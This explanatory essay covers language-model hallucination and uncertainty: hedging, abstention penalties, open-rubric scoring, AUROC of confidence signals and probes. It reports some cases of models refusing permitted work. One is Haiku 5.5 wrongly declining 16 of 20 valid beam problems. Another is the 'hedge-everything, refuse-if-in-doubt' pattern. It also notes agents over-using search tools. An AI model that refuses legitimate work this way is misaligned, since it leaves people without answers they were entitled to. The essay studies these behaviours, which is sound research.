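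A higher score could therefore come partly from more hedging on every answer. A better check is the correlation between how certain the wording sounds and how confident the model is. With the simpler prompts, Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations across their sets of questions, 0.19 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini. Anyone training models on this kind of score should reward that correlation too, or the model may learn to sound moderately doubtful about everything.

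### When a model is consistent and wrong

Suppose a popular website gives the wrong year for the bridge, and the model has learned the error so well that it answers 1847 ten times out of ten. Faithful uncertainty then requires the model to give that date without hedging, so the reader gets a confident error. Yona and colleagues accept this. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge can remove them. The model is in much the same position as the doctor who relied on a mislabelled laboratory report.

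They also claim, less convincingly, that users can act on a faithful hedge whether or not the answer is correct. For someone asking when the bridge opened, knowing that the model would give the same answer tomorrow is useful only as evidence that the answer is right. The example of 60 right answers in a hundred likewise assumes that answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time.

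So faithful uncertainty is useful only to the extent that a model's consistency tracks its correctness. When the two are strongly linked, faithful hedges warn readers of most errors. But when a model consistently repeats a widespread mistake or an outdated fact, the lack of a hedge falsely reassures readers, who may trust the answer even more because the model hedged others.

### A licence to guess

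A model might also use hedging as an excuse to answer everything. Asked for references on an obscure subject, it could list twenty, each marked "I'm not sure this exists" and each with a 5% chance of being real. Every hedge would be faithful, but if checking a reference takes five minutes, the reader would spend an average of 100 minutes to find each real one.

Faithfulness doesn't prevent this, because it governs how a model words an answer, not whether it should give one. Liu and colleagues leave out of their score the few replies in which a model declined to answer, so declining neither gains nor loses points. Rewarding honest confidence doesn't prevent it either, since under the Brier reward an honestly marked guess never scores worse on average than silence. Developers may even have a legal motive to hedge freely, because ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI win the Walters case.

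The remedy is to combine hedging with a minimum level of confidence. A model would state an answer flatly when its confidence is high, mark it as a guess when its confidence is moderate, and decline to answer when its best guess isn't worth the reader's time. As with unmarked guesses, the minimum should be low for a film title and high for a dose of medicine. For any given question, it can be lower if the model marks the guess.

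### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* follows roughly this plan. It tells a model to say "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and to use phrases such as "I think" when its leading guess has a decent chance of being wrong. As a rule of thumb, the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does. It should emphasize its doubt more when it is less sure or an error would do more harm. It should use words rather than percentages unless someone asks for numbers.

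OpenAI ranks silence below a hedged right answer and above a hedged wrong one, and it illustrates this with MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings calculated from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may simply state it, and OpenAI treats adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. The model hasn't memorised the hash of "gremlin", and a guess has practically no chance of being right, so it should recommend a tool instead. Giving a wrong hash breaks the rules even if the model says "I believe" first, though leaving out the hedge is worse.

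Another example fits the ranking less well. On a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI gives the verdict "minor issues" both when the model offers a flawed solution but admits that an assumption is doubtful and when it gives up after several real attempts. OpenAI counts refusing to try because the problem is too hard as a violation.

OpenAI ranks a hedged error below silence and so seems to disagree with Yona and colleagues, who see such an error as a useful hypothesis. The ranking is compatible with a great deal of guessing, though, as long as the hedges are honest. It compares outcomes after someone has checked the answer, while a model has to decide beforehand whether to answer. The Brier reward produces exactly the same order, yet under it an honestly marked guess scores better on average than silence.

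In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They want Claude to be calibrated, which includes acknowledging uncertainty and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. That last requirement is close to faithful uncertainty. A passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* explains this emphasis on honesty: people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world". A faithful hedge lets people trust what a model says about itself, but trusting what it says about the world also requires its confidence to track the facts.

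Askell and Carlsmith also reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" helpfulness. They don't rank a hedged wrong answer consistently above or below silence, so Claude has to judge each case. This lets Claude treat a question about a film differently from one about a medicine, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a particular guess broke the rules. Both documents describe what the companies want rather than what their models do. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its released models didn't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and said that expressing calibrated uncertainty was among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques.

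### When an agent should search or ask

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching the web, running programs or sending messages. When an agent is unsure of a fact, it can often look it up instead of adding "I think". Suppose that it will act on its answer either way. With V for the value of a right answer and H for the harm of a wrong one, a search that raises the chance of being right from p to r is worth its cost s when

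(r − p)(V + H) > s

Suppose V and H are both 10, a search costs 1, and its results are right 95% of the time. The agent should then search whenever p, its chance of being right without searching, is below 90%. If a search costs 6, the agent should search only when p is below 65%. An agent that can't estimate p has to search on every question or follow a crude rule based on the type of question.

Yona and colleagues cite studies in which search agents used their tools far more than necessary. Most tests don't detect this because they grade only the final answer, so an agent that looks up everything can seem well informed. The weakness appears when the tool fails or returns a page that contradicts what the model learned in training. Yona and colleagues want tests to penalise an agent for searching for facts it already knows and for trusting a source that contradicts those facts.

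Agents need more than consistency to decide when to search. Asking a model the same question ten times can use more resources than a single search, so agents need a more efficient signal. A model can also give the same outdated answer every time. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. A model that relied on the 2022 census would answer about 6.1 million, perhaps all ten times, while a search in January 2025 returned an estimate of almost 7 million. An agent should therefore search for facts that change over time even when its answers agree.

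A search can't tell an agent what the user meant. If someone asks for the roster of the Giants, OpenAI wants the model to ask which team, unless it already knows that the user supports the San Francisco baseball team. The model needs to know why it is unsure as well as how unsure it is, because missing knowledge calls for a search and an unclear request calls for a question. Models seldom show that they are unsure what the user meant. *Wrong with Confidence* counts 471 answers to questions that left out what they referred to, and the model stated its assumption or mentioned the missing context first in only 27 of them.

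Asking matters most before an irreversible action. A reader can ignore a doubtful sentence, but an agent can't take back a message it has sent to the wrong person. OpenAI tells its models to look first for missing information in the context or trusted sources, ask the user if doubt remains, and seek confirmation before taking steps that the request doesn't clearly imply. Hedging can't replace asking when another program receives the output, because a payment system will use the account number it gets whether or not the agent was sure.

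## The case for stating the price of an error in the question

Whether a model should guess depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A user asking about a film and a parent asking about a dose of medicine need different treatment, but the stakes are often unclear from the question, and almost always unclear from a test question. Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high.

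### Why a single hidden penalty is not enough

Any fixed penalty is wrong for many questions because some errors do more harm than others. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift, to take two examples from Kalai and colleagues. Anthropic's "net score" deducts one point per error, so on average it rewards any answer that is more likely right than wrong. That threshold is too strict for a question about a film title and far too lenient for one about a drug dose.

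A tester could choose a different penalty for errors on each kind of question, but a model can't adapt to a penalty it isn't given. When the tester keeps the penalty secret, the score partly measures whether the model's default behavior happens to match the tester's preference.

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it states how errors and abstentions are scored. One of their examples includes the words "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", followed by a reminder to abstain if the chance of being right is below 50%. When errors carry no penalty, the added text is an instruction to make a best guess.

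They would add such wording to the main benchmarks rather than build another hallucination test. Testers could then ask the same questions at several penalties, and a good model would answer fewer of them as the penalty rose. The penalties could even be arbitrary, because the model only has to act on the stated figure. Testers wouldn't have to work out how harmful each wrong answer is.

### Four models with and without a stated rule

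To see how stated rules would affect developers, Kalai and colleagues extended their experiment on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Four models had answered each question twice and abstained if they judged that the two answers disagreed. When the questions stated no scoring rule, this check reduced both errors and accuracy. The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring rule stated in each question, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for an error. The table gives average scores per question at the two lower penalties, without and with the check.

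| Model | L = 0, no rule stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, no rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

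The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 when the question stated no rule, but raised it from 0.71 to 0.73 when the question stated one. A developer who cares only about accuracy would reject the check in the first case and adopt it in the second. With stated rules, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, so developers no longer had to choose between fewer errors and a higher reported score.

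When errors carried no penalty and the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. The small accuracy gain therefore came from having a second attempt, and the experiment doesn't show that caution itself improves accuracy. It does show that a system given the scoring rule can be cautious when errors are penalized without losing accuracy when they aren't.

Even a hidden penalty of one point favours the check. Stating the rule also keeps a cautious model from looking ignorant on the accuracy figures that leaderboards display.

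Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 had declined to answer about a third of the plain questions, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question included an instruction to guess.

The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

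The check alone seems to have controlled Gemini 3 Pro's errors better than the stated penalty alone. With the check and no stated rule, the model gave about 61 right answers and 9 wrong ones per hundred questions, which would score 34 points at a penalty of 3. When the question stated that penalty and there was no check, the model scored below zero.

### Raising the stated penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models respond to the size of a stated penalty. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from three tests. They told the models that a right answer earned one point, an abstention earned none, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points. The penalty ranged up to 100 points.

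The models answered nearly every question regardless of the penalty, and the confidence they reported didn't change either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51% at penalties of 10 and above. At those penalties, a model should be at least 91% sure before answering, so by its own estimates GPT-5-nano should have declined most of the questions.

Two features of the prompt may have encouraged the models to answer. It asked for their best answer, even in a second version that also told them to abstain if they weren't confident enough. It also stated the penalty but not the threshold, so a model had to work out that losing 10 points per error means answering only when it is more than 91% confident. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold, which may be one reason their models responded more.

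In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) instead varied the reward for abstaining. They gave GPT-5 mini 14,267 factual questions from PopQA and asked it to report its confidence. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and abstaining earned g points. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + g)/2. The table compares this threshold with what the model did.

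| Stated reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 50% | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% |

Mentioning a small reward for abstaining reduced the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points. Making the reward four times as large reduced the share by only four more points. How often the model abstained seems to have depended mainly on whether a reward was offered, and only slightly on its size.

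The model responded oddly to more extreme penalties and rewards. Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after every abstention to see which withheld answers would have been right. With a reward of 0.4 points for abstaining, the model withheld 48% of its wrong answers when the penalty for an error was one point and 47% when it was 100. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only one, the model should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

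Advice without numbers had a larger effect than most of the changes in scoring. Zong and colleagues added five general principles, including to tell the truth and not to make assumptions without evidence. With the reward at 0.4, this cut the share of questions answered from 69% to 56%, and the share of answers that were wrong from 42% to 36%. However, they ran GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, and it might follow the scoring more closely if it could reason for longer.

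### Permission to abstain and the size of the threshold

Prompts that state a penalty usually also include a reminder that the model may abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the penalty from that of the reminder. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models, taken from different stages of training. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Moon stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording and varied the threshold. In half of the tests, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

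| | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average abstention without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average abstention with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line inviting models to abstain raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the stricter threshold also made the models abstain slightly less often. The models were mostly responding to the invitation to abstain, although the 91% figure alone might suggest that they were following the threshold.

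Models that already abstain 93% of the time can't abstain much more, but Moon also tested four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. Some individual decisions were also inconsistent with any threshold rule. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless its estimate of its chance of being right has changed. Without the line, the 12 versions made such reversals on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version made them on 40%.

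Moon tested whether the models failed because they didn't know how likely their answers were to be right. The prompt showed a model its own answer and the chance that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the chance was 70%, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their answers without being told the chance, raising the threshold increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

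These results are weak evidence about the best current models. The largest model Moon tested had 32 billion parameters. The frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose, whereas the small models showed no detectable increase in abstention between thresholds of 75% and 90% on a similar set of questions. Stronger models may therefore be better at following a stated penalty for errors. But GPT-5 mini, which is much stronger than the models in Moon's main tests, also responded more to the existence of a reward for abstaining than to the size of that reward.

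### Newer models and impossible engineering problems

In the most recent study, *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (October 2026), Yang and Wang gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some were impossible because the stated load would make the beam collapse or the stated speed would burst the disk. Each model could either give its results and mark the problem "solved" or reply "cannot solve".

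The best models needed no stated penalty. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 38 impossible problems in the main set and solved all 38 valid ones. Some slightly older models did much worse. Opus 4.8 rejected none of the 20 impossible beams and only 5 of the 18 impossible disks, although it calculated the limits very precisely when asked for them separately.

Yang and Wang then told eight of the models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost nine and "cannot solve" scored zero, so they should answer only if more than 90% confident. Opus 4.8 now rejected all 18 impossible disks, and Opus 5 went from rejecting 9 to rejecting all 18. Neither rejected a valid disk. Only the gain for Opus 4.8 was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

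Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also became more cautious, but it wrongly declined 16 of the 20 valid beams, after declining none without the rule. This looks like indiscriminate refusal, though it may be partly justified under the stated rule. Haiku had solved only 14 of those 20 beams without the rule. If it couldn't tell which of its solutions were right, a 70% success rate was too low to justify answering when the penalty for an error was nine points.

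The improvement in the Opus models is the best sign that stating a penalty can make a capable model reject bad questions while still answering good ones. However, Yang and Wang tested only one penalty, and they note that their prompt also drew attention to the option of declining. In another of their experiments, rewording the instruction about when to decline, without mentioning points, raised Opus 5's rejections of impossible beams from 3 to 10 out of 20. The models may therefore have responded to the reminder rather than to the nine-point penalty. To find out, someone would have to vary the penalty on these newer models and keep the rest of the wording the same, as Moon did with small models.

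The problems also differ from obscure factual questions, because a model can find the flaw in an impossible beam problem by calculation but cannot work out a birthday it doesn't recall.

### Letting a program apply the threshold

If a model reports useful confidence but doesn't act on it, an ordinary program can compare that confidence with the threshold and withhold any answer that falls short. Wang and colleagues calculated what this would have achieved on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above. They divided each score by 1 + L to keep the results comparable.

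| Model | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |

All ten models scored better this way, but none scored above zero, which is what a model would get by never answering. The program avoided most of the lost points by withholding answers. It couldn't find enough reliable answers to earn a positive score with such high penalties, because the models were often confident when they were wrong.

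Moon tried a similar approach with the small models, using each model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. Moon first adjusted these estimates using questions whose answers were known. Unlike the models, the program then followed the threshold, answering 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, it also scored clearly better than the models did with the abstention line.

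The adjustment didn't transfer reliably to other questions. When Moon made it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and applied it to PopQA, the program answered too many questions at a threshold of 75% and scored lower than if it had answered none. A program can apply a penalty for errors exactly, but its results still depend on the quality of the confidence estimates it receives.

This evidence doesn't refute the case for open rubrics as tests. Kalai and colleagues propose them partly to expose overconfidence, and a test that current models fail can still show developers what to improve. But a model that abstains often at a penalty of 3 may be doing so only because the instructions invite it to. Testers need to ask the same questions at several penalties and check whether the model drops its least reliable answers first as the penalty rises. Until models do this dependably,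 a company that tells its chatbot it will lose 99 points for an error can't assume that the chatbot will be 99% sure before it answers.

### Who would set the price

Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold. In the invented cases from earlier, the penalty for a wrong film title was a fifth as large as the reward for a right one, and the penalty for a wrong dose was a hundred times as large. Users don't type such figures into a chatbot. They usually know the stakes best but would struggle to put a number on them. Ordinary wording such as "only tell me if you're sure" is more realistic, and the results from I-CALM suggest that it might work at least as well.

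The company that offers the chatbot could set the penalty for an error in the instructions it gives the model before any user arrives. A pharmacy could choose a high penalty and a film website a low one. But a single penalty suits a whole service badly, since the pharmacy's customers also ask about minor matters such as parking. A company might also count only its own losses. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake because a tribunal held it responsible, but a company that expects its customers to bear the losses has less reason to set a high penalty. Someone whom the chatbot falsely accuses of a crime has no say in how the penalty is set.

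When a question doesn't state the penalty for an error, the model has to infer how serious an error would be, as a good pharmacist does without being told that a wrong dose is dangerous. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated penalties, chosen to suit each context, could measure this ability, though they admit it is hard to compare different harms. Open rubrics deliberately don't test it, because they tell the model the penalty. A model could respond perfectly to every stated penalty and still treat a parent's question about a child's medicine like one about a film when the parent doesn't mention a penalty.

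## Can a model tell its guesses from its knowledge?

A model can withhold or mark its guesses only if it has some signal that distinguishes them from answers based on knowledge. Without one, it must state all its answers plainly, hedge them all or give none. The case for guessing also depends on this signal, because in the earlier example of a hundred questions, guessing beat silence only when the user could tell which answers were guesses.

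### How researchers read a model's confidence

As a model writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program can record the probability of each piece the model chose, or the gap between that probability and the runner-up's. These numbers are a flawed measure of the model's confidence in an answer because they depend on wording as well as content. For example, "1847" and "In 1847" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them.

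Researchers can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of a "yes", which they call P(True). In a variant called P(IK), for "I know", they ask the model whether it knows the answer before it gives one. Moon presented the two options in both orders and averaged the results so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for confidence.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. It is 0 if all ten answers agree, and about 0.9 for the earlier bridge example, where they split six, three and one. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, favour sampling partly because commercial services often hide their models' probabilities.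 They also prove that the usual method, counting how often the most common answer appears, is biased upwards. If a model is evenly split between two dates, the more frequent one will appear about 6.2 times in ten on average, which looks like 62% confidence when the true figure is 50%. They correct this by picking the answer from one batch of samples and counting its frequency in another.

The easiest method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, as a percentage. The most technical one uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers collect activations for answers they have already marked right or wrong, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models.

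### AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5.

Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones with 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every confidence would worsen the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

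The same model can score very differently depending on the method. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), which tests models on questions about tables of data, Gemini's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.81, while P(True) scored 0.51, about chance level. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four methods on 200 trivia questions with each of two small models, and found no method that was best on both. Semantic entropy came first on one model, with 0.89, and last on the other, with 0.69. On that second model, simply comparing the wording of repeated answers scored 0.84. The margins of error overlapped, so these rankings are uncertain.

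### What it costs to remove errors

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most lay between 0.70 and 0.85. To show what such values mean in practice, they simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew each answer's confidence score at random, using a distribution weighted toward high scores for right answers and one weighted toward low scores for wrong answers. The two distributions overlapped enough to give an AUROC of 0.71. They then adjusted the scores until the calibration was almost perfect, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold, which they gradually raised.

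Cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the share discarded was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only once the AUROC reached about 0.95.

A smaller invented example shows why good calibration doesn't prevent the loss. A model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right, and its confidence matches its success rate at every level.

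| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Total right at this level or above | Total wrong at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 37 | 3 |
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 53 | 7 |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 65 | 15 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 75 | 25 |

To make no more than five errors, the model has to abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%, which discards 38 of its 75 right answers. At every confidence level where it abstains, at least half of the answers are right. Its AUROC is 0.76. Another model could be just as well calibrated with 78 answers at 95% confidence, 74 of them right, and 22 at about 5%, one of them right. That model could abstain on the 22 and lose only one right answer.

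### How much depends on the 5% target

The 5% target is a choice, and the loss rises steeply as the target gets stricter. The table shows what a perfectly calibrated model should do at different error penalties, based on the two distributions from the simulation.

| Error penalty L | Confidence needed to answer | Errors left per 100 questions | Right answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25 | 0% |
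| 1 | 50% | 20 | 4% |
| 3 | 75% | 10 | 30% |
| 4.6 | 82% | 5 | 54% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.7 | 89% |

The 5% target suits someone who thinks an error does about 4.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The direct calculation gives a loss of 54% at this target, slightly above the simulated 52%. The model should answer almost every question and accept 20 errors if the penalty is 1, but withhold nearly every answer if the penalty is 100, as in the earlier drug-dose case.

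The target is also less strict than it sounds, because it counts errors as a share of all questions. After abstaining, the simulated model gives about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones per hundred questions, so 12% of the answers it gives are still wrong. With the same distributions, lowering that share to 5% would discard about 97% of the right answers.

These figures depend on the shapes that Yona and colleagues chose for the distributions, but a minimum loss can be calculated without them. A decision to answer or abstain is a confidence signal with only two levels, and its AUROC is the average of the share of right answers it keeps and the share of errors it removes. Merging the levels of a calibrated signal into two can't raise its AUROC. A calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 that removes 80% of the errors can therefore keep at most 62% of the right answers, since 62 and 80 average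 71, so it loses at least 38%. If 80% of the errors are still removed, the minimum loss at 0.85 is 10%, well below the simulated 28%, and from 0.90 the loss could in principle be zero. Yona and colleagues advise researchers to publish the whole trade-off curve, because a single AUROC doesn't show such differences.

### Measurements on newer models

Much of the evidence that Yona and colleagues cite comes from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. A more recent comparison is the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which a model abstained if its two answers differed. The published scores show how well this check separated right answers from wrong ones.

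| Model | Right answers kept | Errors removed | AUROC of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 68% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Grok 4 | 73% | 68% | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 33% | 0.63 |

Gemini 3 Pro began with 71 right answers and 28 errors per hundred questions, close to the 75 and 25 of the simulation. The check removed about two thirds of its errors and 14% of its right answers. In the simulation, removing the same share of errors would have removed about 38% of the right answers. The AUROC values in the table probably understate what these models can do, because two samples give only a crude signal. Claude's figure is probably also low because it had declined about a third of the questions before the check, and those may have included the errors that were easiest to detect.

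In the largest recent survey, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for answers and confidence percentages on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering subjects from law to physics. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.77. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.65, below two open models from OpenAI that scored about 0.80. A model's average can hide weak subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on applied and professional questions (0.89) but not at all in natural science (0.49), though Cacioli had results for only 981 questions from this model.

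The prompt didn't ask the models to reason first, and how the question is asked affects the results. Twenty of the models also took another test, in which they could keep or withdraw each answer. A model's rank on one test didn't predict its rank on the other at all.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a higher AUROC, 0.92, for GPT-5's stated confidence on 108 medical questions. But GPT-5 got about 94% of them right, so the result depends on about six errors, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.87 with the same accuracy.

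### Ways to improve the signal

Combining two weak signals can work better than collecting more of one. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that reason at length before answering. They compared stated confidence, agreement among sampled answers, and the simple average of the two.

| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
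|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Other sciences | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

On average, two samples with both signals beat eight samples with agreement alone in all three subject groups, though not in every subject. In law, for example, which is grouped here with the humanities, two samples with both signals scored 0.65 and eight with agreement alone scored 0.67. Most of the benefit came from the second sample, which is useful because each sample requires another long chain of reasoning. With eight samples, the combined signal reached 0.94 on 60 competition problems in mathematics but only 0.68 in law. Del and colleagues point out that developers train such models heavily on mathematics.

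Probes have produced some of the highest scores, but many are misleading. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 detection methods on six sets of questions. In four of the sets, the prompt contained both the correct answer and a false one. A program that only compared the wording of the two answers, without looking inside any model, scored 0.98 on one of these sets. A probe with a similar score on that set may have learned nothing about the model's uncertainty.

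Two of the sets don't have this flaw. On one, HaluBench, two kinds of probe still scored about 0.91, while the methods that learn without labelled examples did little better than chance. On the other, RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. RAGTruth tests whether a text stays faithful to documents the model was given, so those low scores are weak evidence about recalling facts. The HaluBench result is encouraging, although an automated judge supplied the labels.

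A probe that works on one subject may also fail on another. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained probes on fewer than ten neurons of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The probes scored 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia, and 0.63, which is close to useless, on a set of more open-ended questions. The biomedical score is above 0.95, a level that, according to Yona and colleagues, no method had reached on knowledge-heavy tasks.

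### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced one mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions. They looked for features, patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable ideas, and found "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known names and answers, which suppress the default and let the model answer that Jordan played basketball. An invented name, Michael Batkin, leaves the default in place, and the model replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

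This is good evidence that a model can have an internal signal of ignorance that affects what it does. But the signal responds to whether a name is familiar, and a name can be familiar even when the model lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that the familiar name had switched off the refusal. The model declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a much less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

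The study covers a few prompts on one small, now old model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. Their work therefore shows how some hallucinations can arise, but not what share arise this way.

### Errors made with high confidence

The hardest errors to catch are those that look like knowledge on every available signal. Many wrong answers come with high stated confidence. In Wang and colleagues' study of stated penalties, Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% on Humanity's Last Exam, and its stated confidence differed from its success rate by about 50 points on average. In Cacioli's survey, Gemma 4 31B got 32 questions wrong that an older Gemma model had got right, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 91%.

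A model can write "90%" whatever its internal state, so a high percentage may only be a habit of speech. Agreement between samples is better evidence. After the check in the SimpleQA experiment, 13% of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro still gave were wrong, as were 25% of GPT-5's and 37% of Claude Opus 4.5's. In each case the model had given what it judged to be the same wrong answer twice. Some of these matches were luck, because a model that gives a particular wrong date 60% of the time will give it twice in 36% of pairs. More samples would expose many of those errors, but not the ones that the model makes every time. Yona and colleagues cite several studies that found factual errors with high internal confidence.

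Errors that look exactly like right answers on the signal in use limit how well any method can tell the two apart. If they make up a share h of a model's errors, the signal's AUROC can't exceed 1 − h/2, even if it identifies all the other errors perfectly. If they make up a third, the maximum is about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.95 is possible only if they make up no more than a tenth.

### Whether the limit is fundamental

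Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information to separate truth from error perfectly. They note that probes for truthfulness often fail on new subjects, and they cite an experiment in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to misbehaviour, but the training didn't carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues take this to mean that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent. That is plausible, although the training may also have been the wrong kind for the purpose.

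In its account of the research by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. This is compatible with the conjecture, since a model can always avoid errors by saying less, and the conjecture is about how many right answers it would lose by doing so.

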